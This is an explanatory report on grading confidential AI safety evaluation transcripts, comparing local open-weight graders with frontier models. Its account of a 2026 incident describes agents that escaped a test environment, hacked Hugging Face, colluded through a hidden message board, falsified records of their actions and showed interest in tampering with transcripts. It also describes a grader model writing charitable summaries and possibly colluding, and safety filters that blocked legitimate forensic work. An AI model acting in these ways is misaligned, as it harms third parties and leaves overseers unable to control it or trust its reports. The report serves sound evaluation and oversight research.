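# Grading confidential AI safety evaluations when transcripts cannot be sent to frontier models

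## Why can some evaluation transcripts not be sent to a frontier model?

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for capabilities or behaviour that could lead to harm. For example, it might measure whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it leaves files alone after a user has told it to. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside organisations and government institutes run them too, often before the public gets access. Each attempt at a task produces a transcript, which is the full record of that run. In most large evaluations, a second language model called the grader (many researchers say "judge" or "autograder") reads the transcript and scores it against written criteria.

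Evaluators would like to grade transcripts with a frontier model, one of the most capable available. But most frontier models are hosted on servers run by their provider or a cloud company, so whatever the grader reads leaves the evaluator's machines. Some transcripts are not allowed to leave because they contain trade secrets, hazardous knowledge, personal data or classified material. The evaluator then uses a smaller model that it runs itself, a model from the company it is testing, or human graders.

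### What a transcript contains and who reads it

Transcripts have grown long because the model under test usually works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A transcript includes the instructions, the model's replies, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from researchers at the British and American government testing bodies and several other organisations. It may also include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Developers usually keep the unedited version, called "raw" chain of thought, from the public.

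The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, of agents based on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises from a private collection. The institute wanted to learn more from them than the pass rate. One agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another had triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%, so a low score for either could have understated what the model could do.

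Evaluation transcripts can contain as much text as several thousand novels, which is too much for people to read between the end of testing and a release date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it infeasible to review every transcript manually when it looked for models that had cheated on its tests. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using three reviewer models instead. Each receives the transcript, a rubric (the scoring criteria, with examples), the original score and information about the intended solution. Each returns the kinds of cheating it found, with a justification and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported the detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

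Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to read some transcripts before building a grader and to check its verdicts against human labels afterwards. They also recommend using the most recent, capable models as graders, since these tend to follow complex rubrics better. Confidentiality can prevent researchers from using those models.

### Whose secrets, and from whom

Developers guard raw chain of thought closely. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, gives two reasons why OpenAI showed users only a summary. The commercial reason was to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's reasoning. OpenAI also feared that disclosure would create pressure to clean up the reasoning during training, and that a model might then learn to keep bad thoughts out of what it writes. Without that cleanup, the reasoning may contain unsafe material.

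Outside evaluators sometimes see a model's raw chain of thought. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, had access to it when evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Grading those transcripts with a model hosted by one of the four companies would have put the reasoning of the other three companies' models on a competitor's servers. The existence of an unreleased model can also be secret, so METR refers to each one by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation may see what the model writes.

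Evaluators also have confidential material, which they often need to keep from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains why. If test questions get into a model's training data, the test no longer measures how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. Some questions are dangerous in themselves, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, and the transcript will also contain a useful answer if the model is capable and willing to give one. A developer who knows exactly how an evaluator scores models can also tune a model to score well. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, whose software detected the official emissions test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time.

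The clearest case of an evaluator protecting its questions comes from outside safety testing. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* sets out the rules for a well-known series of reasoning puzzles. The foundation requires every provider whose model it tests to agree to zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store what a customer sends. It still calls the puzzles it uses "Semi-Private" because it accepts that some may leak through outside servers over time, and it keeps a further set for a few trusted parties. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep customers' conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the retention period was 30 days and that Anthropic later moved to soften the rule.

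Grading can expose more to a developer than testing does. A developer that hosts the model under test could already see the prompts. Grading also requires the rubric, and in CAISI's design the grader receives material such as a reference exploit, which is a worked example of the attack that solves the task. If the developer's own model does the grading, the rubric and this material pass through the developer's servers.

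Some transcripts contain personal data, which is kept confidential to protect the people it describes rather than the developer or the evaluator. For example, an evaluator checking a chatbot's medical advice may have transcripts of real conversations in which patients name their illnesses and drugs. The evaluator can sometimes still use a hosted grader. Anthropic's *API and data retention* permits customers to process protected health information, the category that the US health-privacy law HIPAA covers, if they have signed a special agreement and use an account set up for the purpose. An evaluator without such an agreement has to remove the personal details or grade the conversations elsewhere.

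The law decides who may read classified information, whatever the parties agree between themselves. Anthropic ran into this when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, on a classifier that identifies conversations about building nuclear weapons. The NNSA had to keep certain information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could hand over its material. Instead, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic then tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. On live traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic concluded that invented prompts represent such ambiguous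 cases poorly.

### METR's data categories

An organisation that handles several of these secrets needs a rule for telling them apart. METR (2026) published a simplified version of its rule in August 2026, in an account of two security incidents.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Transcripts and results that METR has made public | None listed |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results that involve only public models and information; transcripts from public models | Keys to public models |
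| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or with hidden chain of thought | Keys to hidden chain of thought, to non-public models, or to models without production safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

METR keeps categories 3 and 4 behind information barriers and tries to make the other two easy to work with. Transcripts from the same model can fall into different categories. A public model's ordinary replies belong in category 2, but they move to category 3 if the hidden reasoning is attached.

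METR sorts by how secret a model's output is. An otherwise public model that METR uses under zero data retention stays in category 2, because that setting limits what the provider keeps and does not make the output more secret. A model with its safeguards disabled goes into category 3, and so does a model to which a government has restricted access. METR does not state which graders may read which category, but the scheme shows that the problem with hosted graders starts at category 3, where transcripts contain what a developer disclosed to METR and withheld from everyone else. Sending a category 2 transcript to a hosted grader reveals information about a model that the grader's provider could have tried for itself.

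This kind of sorting can also go wrong. In May 2026, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data to anyone who found the flaw. The database was supposed to hold nothing above category 2, but it contained some category 3 material. An outside security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it.

### Local does not mean small

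These rules concern where a grader runs and who controls the machine, not how large the grader is. A local grader is any grader that runs inside the boundary the transcript may not leave, and it can be a very strong model.

Governments have brought frontier models inside such boundaries. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, in what Anthropic believed to be the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Claude was being tested there, but machines that can run a model for testing can also run it for grading. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced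 or removed safeguards.

The developer can also be the one that restricts where transcripts go. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined some 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning on OpenAI's premises, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them.

An outside evaluator that grades transcripts on its own computers usually has to use a weaker grader, because it cannot run the strongest models there. Running a model requires its weights, the numbers that training produces. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives its owner a strong reason not to release the weights. The evaluator is left with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and can use only those that fit on its hardware. Grading with the developer's own model avoids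 the loss of strength but raises a concern about independence, since graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, as Dubois and colleagues note.

### How to measure a grader

Researchers measure how much accuracy they lose by using a weaker grader by comparing its scores with reference labels from experts or from an elaborate procedure that they trust more. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, is typical. Three annotators labelled each of 200 runs, and the researchers compared three language models with the majority vote. The models did well at spotting improper file access but worse at judging whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did across a long log.

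A grader may give a yes-or-no verdict or a score on a scale. Apollo Research, a safety lab, has its graders rate severity from 1 to 10. The invented example below uses such a scale and counts a score of 5 or more as a failure.

| Transcript | Reference score | Grader's score | Real failure? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| B | 2 | 2 | no | no |
| C | 4 | 5 | no | yes |
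| D | 6 | 4 | yes | no |
| E | 8 | 6 | yes | yes |
| F | 9 | 8 | yes | yes |

Recall is the share of real failures that the grader flags. Here it flags E and F but misses D, so recall is two out of three, or 67%. Specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that the grader leaves unflagged. It wrongly flags C, so specificity is also 67%. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a recall of 94.8% and a specificity of 100% on the invented prompts.

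Rank correlation measures how well the grader puts the transcripts in the right order, regardless of the size of the scores. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a transcript's two ranks and n is the number of transcripts. Only C and D have swapped places, so the result is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Mean absolute error is the average gap between a transcript's two scores. The gaps here are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the error is one point.

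A grader can rank work correctly and still give scores that are far from a human's. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed from each other by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated calls made a model's score more consistent but no more accurate.

The remaining measures correct for agreement that occurs by chance. If 2 transcripts in 100 contain a failure, a grader that never flags anything agrees with the reference 98% of the time but is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The grader that never flags anything gets 0. In the six-transcript example, the verdicts agree on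 four transcripts, chance would produce agreement on three, and kappa is 0.33.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreements. It also handles more than two raters, missing labels and ratings on a scale. For the yes-or-no verdicts here, alpha is 0.39. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is meant for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between transcripts and how much comes from the raters. The version that also penalises a grader for being consistently harsher or milder than the reference gives 0.90 for the example.

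So the same grader gets a rank correlation of 0.94 but a kappa of 0.33. Its two wrong verdicts are on C and D, the transcripts closest to the line between harmless and harmful. A small scoring error there barely changes the ranking but reverses the verdict.

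## How are confidential transcripts graded in practice?

Evaluators who cannot send transcripts to their preferred grader can run an open-weight model on their own machines, have people read the transcripts, use a hosted model on special terms agreed with its provider, or work at the developer's premises with the developer's own model. The most detailed evidence comes from one cyberattack in July 2026. The company that was attacked analysed its records with an open-weight model. Outside investigators later analysed the developer's records of the same attack, using a model that had taken part in it.

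### Open-weight models on local machines

AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and wanted to use language models to work out what had happened. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried frontier models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the frontier models as Claude Opus and Fable.

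Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The security team used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. The team estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. No attacker data or credentials left Hugging Face's systems, which the company counted as a second benefit, though it was not the reason for the switch. Hugging Face advised other companies to vet a capable local model and have it ready before they need one.

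This was forensic work, not a safety evaluation, and Hugging Face published no accuracy figures for GLM-5.2. But transcripts of hacking evaluations contain the same kind of material, so safety filters can stop an evaluator from using a hosted grader even where confidentiality rules allow it.

Privacy is a more common reason for grading locally. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) studies small open-weight models that rate counselling sessions on an institution's own hardware, so that no recording leaves it. The study assesses human trainees, but the privacy problem is the same as for conversations with a chatbot. On sessions not used for training, the models' ratings, combined with a few measures of nonverbal behaviour, correlated at 0.53 with an expert's overall impression. The researchers consider this good enough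 to show which trainees a teacher should look at first. They leave matching the scores to fixed levels of quality for later work, but a safety evaluator would need that step to give yes-or-no verdicts.

Some evaluators combine local and hosted graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested an AI dental-hygiene coach with a local grader, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and two hosted ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers sent no patient data to the hosted models. All the graders scored the same 1,200 generated responses, so the researchers could check whether the small local model made similar decisions to the large hosted ones. An evaluator with secret transcripts could run this kind of check on harmless substitutes, although Anthropic's experience with its nuclear classifier suggests that invented material leaves out the hardest cases.

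The dental researchers also chose their graders to test for favouritism towards related models. They used Gemma as a neutral control because it was not related to the model behind the coach or to the source of the coach's training data. An evaluator can do this only if it has several graders to choose from. Local graders built for safety work include *aipsy-judge* (2026), which scores chatbots for psychological safety.

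### Human readers

In a pilot by Google, the auditing institute AVERI and the benchmarking group MLCommons, people did the grading by hand. A person can sign a confidentiality agreement or hold a security clearance, and can read a transcript without copying it to another company's servers.

This does not scale to long agent transcripts. The investigators who went to OpenAI had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even if each had been only one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 30 years to read them all once.

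People can still read a sample of the transcripts or check what a model has picked out, and OpenAI's investigators did both. In the second case, though, people see only what the model picked out.

### Hosted models on special terms

A provider can also agree to terms that let an evaluator handle secret material through the provider's hosted service. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the raw chain of thought remotely, along with a "railfree" version of the model and a setup guide for outside assessors.

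METR does not say which model graded the resulting transcripts, so this case is an example of hosted access to secret reasoning, but not necessarily of hosted grading. Grading with another OpenAI model would have kept the reasoning inside OpenAI, while using any other host would have required a separate agreement.

The terms applied to METR's conclusions as well as its data. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its post only for confidentiality. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

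### The investigation at OpenAI

The best-documented case of a developer's own model grading confidential transcripts is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to carry it out. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 of them.

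OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed. How training had produced the behaviour was out of scope.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software system. About 700 of these later took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues worked from more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and from the roughly 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chain of thought.

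A grader can only find what is in the transcripts it receives. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. OpenAI later calculated that this set held only around 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for the message board's address. To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had a model search the transcripts for each message's author. It found a likely author for 99. Because many transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

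### GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader

The investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists Sol as one of the two models involved in the intrusion. The other, an internal research model, accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, but the investigators could not question it because OpenAI had shut it down. Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the final set, so about a tenth of the transcripts the grader read came from other copies of itself.

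OpenAI's safety filters for hacking content caused the investigators trouble at first, as other providers' filters had for Hugging Face. OpenAI then let them use Sol without those filters, which Wijk and colleagues call crucial. It also provided a version of Sol without safeguards for part of the analysis, and raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute to speed up the reading. The investigators were working with the company that controlled the filters, whereas Hugging Face could only change models when filters stopped it.

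Sol graded the transcripts in a series of sweeps, each aimed at one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving humans or trying to alert them. There were twelve sweeps over the full set. In each, Sol read every transcript in sections short enough to process at once. It listed the relevant entries, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Further Sol agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, investigated them in the transcripts and wrote reports.

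These reports came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many of the agents' messages and excerpts from many transcripts, but Sol had usually chosen the excerpts. For three of the twelve sweeps, including the one on evading security checks, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

The 1,300 transcripts had no reference labels, so nobody can calculate Sol's recall or specificity. The report's partial checks are not very reassuring. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, and the investigators judged three to six of them to be real. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. A later sweep written to detect this falsification found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message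 board.

The wording of the criteria also affected the results. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of tampering.

### Errors, charity and possible deception

Wijk and colleagues call their reliance on Sol a limitation, partly because they probably did not catch all of its errors. While they were drafting a figure, an analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and they did not notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Spot checks were difficult because the messages made little sense without a lot of context, and because Sol's reports were long and hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

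Sol's summaries also tended to favor the agent in the transcript. In one example, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The Sol agent summarizing the episode did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive, an omission the investigators found substantially misleading.

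They then had a second analysis agent review the behaviour. The second agent said the first might have *overstated* the problem, since the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board and might have believed that the repository's owner approved too. Neither analysis agent plainly lied, and the investigators had no specific evidence that either had understated the deception on purpose. But a second opinion, which is a standard way to catch a grader's mistakes, pushed the assessment further in the wrong direction here. Asking copies of the same model can even out random errors, but it does little to correct a bias they all share.

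This leaning matters a great deal in a misconduct investigation because several of the seven questions were about motives and concealment, and the answers depend on how a reader interprets an agent's reasoning. The investigators concluded, largely from Sol's sweeps, that agents rarely seemed motivated to hide from humans. A charitable grader would produce the same finding whether or not it was true. The investigators acknowledge that their scans could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

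The third limitation is that the method had no protection against a deceptive grader. Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that reading about this could have made it more inclined to collude. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have. Ordinary spot checks would do little to catch such a grader, because it could accurately describe every passage it cites and leave out the incriminating ones.

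Better prompts fixed some of the problems, but the investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. They defend the method on the grounds that they had only days, and that with this much data a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in that time. That is a good reason to use a model, but not by itself a reason the model had to be Sol.

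### Confidentiality and independence

Wijk and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI forbade them to use other companies' models or open-weight models, or whether using them was merely impractical. Either is plausible. Using a rival's hosted model would have meant sending that company OpenAI's raw chain of thought, which OpenAI guarded closely. The investigators' private report included more than a hundred excerpts, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty word for word. Some of the others are paraphrased in the public report.

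An open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem. But it would have needed hardware and setup time, and the first visit was only supposed to last two days. GLM-5.2 had handled Hugging Face's 17,000 events, but the transcripts at OpenAI were a far larger job.

The investigation shows that confidentiality can limit an evaluator's independence as well as its capability. Hugging Face gave up the frontier models it had wanted, but it chose its own grader and controlled how it ran. The investigators at OpenAI had a frontier grader with its filters off and an enormous usage allowance, but they depended on the company under investigation for the transcripts, the grader and the credits to run it. The grader had also been a participant in the events. A stronger model from the same developer would make fewer mistakes, but it would not remove the conflict of interest.

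OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from what the investigators published. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also write that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

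METR described similar pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim about a company if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Using a developer's own model as the grader adds to this pressure, because an evaluator that loses the developer's goodwill can no longer use the model.

An open-weight model from another family, running inside OpenAI, could have graded a random sample of, say, 50 transcripts, and the investigators could have read the passages on which it and Sol disagreed. This would have recovered part of the independence with little effort, since a sample can be enough to reveal a bias. It would also have directly tested whether Sol's summaries were charitable and made it harder for Sol to leave things out unnoticed. The check's value would depend on how well the second grader could follow transcripts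 millions of tokens long, because many of a weak grader's disagreements would be its own mistakes.

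## How much worse are small graders than frontier graders?

A small local grader usually catches fewer real failures than a frontier grader, but the size of the gap depends on what it is grading. When the text is short and the question is a clear yes or no, good small open-weight models come within a few points of the strongest hosted ones. On long agent transcripts they make about twice as many mistakes, and some miss nearly every failure.

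Researchers give a model's size as its number of weights, or parameters, with "B" for billions. An evaluator can run a 4B or 9B model on one good graphics card, while a 397B model needs a server with several. Some comparisons include no open-weight models and instead use the cheap hosted models that providers sell alongside their best ones, such as GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. These are imperfect stand-ins for a local grader, because providers rarely disclose how large they are. Most of the models in these studies now have successors, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

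### Severity scores for coding agents

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 hosted models on 2,904 transcripts of coding agents. Apollo took real coding sessions and had a model insert one of five kinds of failure into each: exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, or a broad category of security problems. Each grader received the full transcript and a rubric for one kind of failure, and scored the severity from 1 to 10. It was not given a description of the inserted failure, its location or its intended severity.

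The reference labels came from a more elaborate procedure in which several models, told what had been inserted, scored, reviewed and corrected each other's work. Apollo adjusted this procedure until the labels matched its staff's judgement on 99 of 100 transcripts checked by hand.

Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both reached a rank correlation of 0.89 with the reference. The small hosted models did much worse, with 0.72 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Extended reasoning (a chain of thought before the verdict) raised the small models' correlations by 0.06 to 0.09, which closed less than half of the gap. The frontier models' correlations hardly changed, perhaps because Apollo's output format already made every grader write a structured justification.

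Even the best graders were often wrong about the exact score. Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 5 had a mean absolute error of 0.96 points and Opus 4.8 had one of 1.00. Small models' scores were more scattered, and each model made a different kind of error. Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to flag violations, GPT-5.4 Mini found them but understated their severity, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes graded how well the agent had done its task instead.

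In one of Apollo's worked examples, graders differed widely over the same facts. An agent saved a website token in a configuration file and correctly noted that tokens of this type are visible to the public by design. The reference score was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a 1, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each gave a 3. The small GPT-5.4 Nano was furthest off, giving an 8 after constructing a worst case in which the token was a serious leak. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from the same provider, was only one point closer, with a 7.

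Larger and newer models also gave more consistent scores when they graded the same transcript again, so averaging several scores from one model helped the small models most. Averaging scores from different models worked better, because their biases partly cancelled out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together reached a correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92. Two cheap models together often beat one expensive model. Apollo chose the best combinations using the same transcripts it tested them on, so these gains are an upper limit.

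Apollo's main caveat is that models produced the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with other models, whether or not those models are right. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than any model agreed with the reference. If the models that produced the labels shared the frontier graders' grading tendencies, the real gap between small and frontier graders is smaller than the study reports.

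### Open-weight graders and human labels

Comparisons with human labels avoid that problem, and some include models that an evaluator could run locally. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, Anthropic's tool for generating and grading behavioural tests, compared 11 graders with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers judged OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the small hosted model o4-mini less suitable. But they had refined their prompts by studying the two Claude models' mistakes, which gave those models an advantage. GPT-5 is also a strong model, but its scores for the same transcript varied much more than those of the Claude models.

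*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 2,458 yes-or-no questions about whether a text meets one requirement, such as not revealing hidden instructions to the user. In one example, an assistant correctly refused to paste a secret key but told the user about the hidden rule that forbade it. A grader that detected only the refusal gave the wrong answer. Two groups of people labelled every question independently and then resolved their disagreements.

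About two thirds of the questions are about research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest are about transcripts of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, so random guessing would score 50.

| Grader | Type | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted, frontier | 91.4 | 89.4 |
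| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted, frontier | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted, frontier | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight, very large | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open-weight, mid-sized | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open-weight, small | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open-weight, small | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-weight, small, from 2024 | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | | 94.5 | 90.5 |

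Qwen3.5-9B was only 3 points behind GPT-5.4 on the research reports, but 18 points behind on the coding transcripts. Length is one likely reason, but coding transcripts also contain tool calls, failed attempts and repairs, and the answer to a question may depend on several of them. On questions about tool use, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 64.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong hosted model, scored only 72.1 on these questions.

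Kimi K2.6 came within a point of Opus 4.7 on the coding transcripts, so open weights alone are not much of a handicap. *OSReward* (2026) found a similar pattern among 27 graders of agents that operate a computer. The best open-weight graders came close behind the best hosted ones, and the smaller open-weight models accounted for most of the gap between the two groups. An evaluator with enough hardware to run a very large open-weight model therefore loses much less grading quality than one with a single graphics card.

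The prompt can also account for part of a small grader's deficit. Peng and colleagues tried a stricter instruction on a fifth of the questions, telling six graders to answer yes only if the text met the requirement explicitly and completely. On coding transcripts, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B gained 8.5, while Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. If an evaluator reuses a prompt written for a frontier grader, a local grader's score may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

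The figures in the table also apply only when the grader answers one question at a time. When the researchers asked four or five questions about a coding transcript at once, every grader they tried lost accuracy, often by ten points or more. If the questions are asked separately, the grader has to read the whole transcript again for each one.

### Dangers that build up over several steps

Safety evaluators mostly need to know whether anything in a transcript was dangerous, which is harder than checking one stated requirement. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 agent transcripts, about half of them unsafe. A model wrote the transcripts, and five human reviewers checked the labels. The transcripts average only about 4,000 tokens, but in some of them a danger planted early takes effect several turns later.

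The table gives each grader's recall, and a specificity worked out from the published precision and recall.

| Grader | Type | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted, frontier | 87% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted, frontier | 74% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open-weight, very large | 70% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Open-weight, small | 21% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-weight, small | 90% | 2% |
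| LlamaGuard3-8B | Open-weight safety filter | 4% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Guard | Open-weight safety filter | 0.4% | 99% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the highest recall of these graders, but it flagged almost every transcript, safe or unsafe. Qwen3.5-4B did worse than chance, flagging a larger share of the safe transcripts than of the unsafe ones. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B had about the same specificity as GPT-5.4 but missed 30% of the unsafe transcripts, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4.

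The same small model did far better on easier material. On R-Judge, an older collection of real agent records that average about 470 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B judged 81% of the records correctly and GPT-5.2 judged 91%. On ATBench they scored 46% and 69%, so the gap grew from 10 to 23 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also asked the graders to name the source of the danger. GPT-5.4 got this right for 34% of the unsafe transcripts and Qwen3.5-397B for 8%. Qwen3.5-397B beat GPT-5.4 by 84% to 74% where a user had openly asked for something harmful, but given its low overall score, this may only mean that it tended to name the user as the source regardless of the actual one. Both models did badly when a tool had secretly behaved maliciously.

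The two filters at the bottom of the table are guard models, which are small models trained to flag unsafe content. They do badly on agent transcripts. *StepGuard* (2026) compared three guard models of 7B or 8B parameters with GPT-5.4. On three collections of whole transcripts, GPT-5.4 averaged 83% accuracy and the guard models averaged between 47% and 58%. On one of two collections where the models judged single steps, all three guard models were more accurate than GPT-5.4, scoring 80% to 82% against its 69%. On the other, they caught few of the unsafe steps, and one caught none.

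*AgentDoG* (2026) suggests that guard models do poorly on agent transcripts because developers train many of them on single prompts and short conversations, which look very different. *BraveGuard* (2026) supports this explanation with its finding that existing guard models averaged 39% accuracy on long transcripts of computer use, while guard models trained on such transcripts averaged 82%. A small model's failure on agent transcripts therefore does not prove that the model is too small for the job.

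### Specialist knowledge

Evaluations of hazardous biology ask more of a grader than attention, because it may need to know the subject to recognise a correct answer. The research organisation RAND has tested this. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five grading methods on four tests that human experts had already scored:

- PERSUADE has 235 school essays.
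- HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests.
- BioTAQ has 48 answers to questions about sensitive laboratory biology.
- TwistDNA has 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software.

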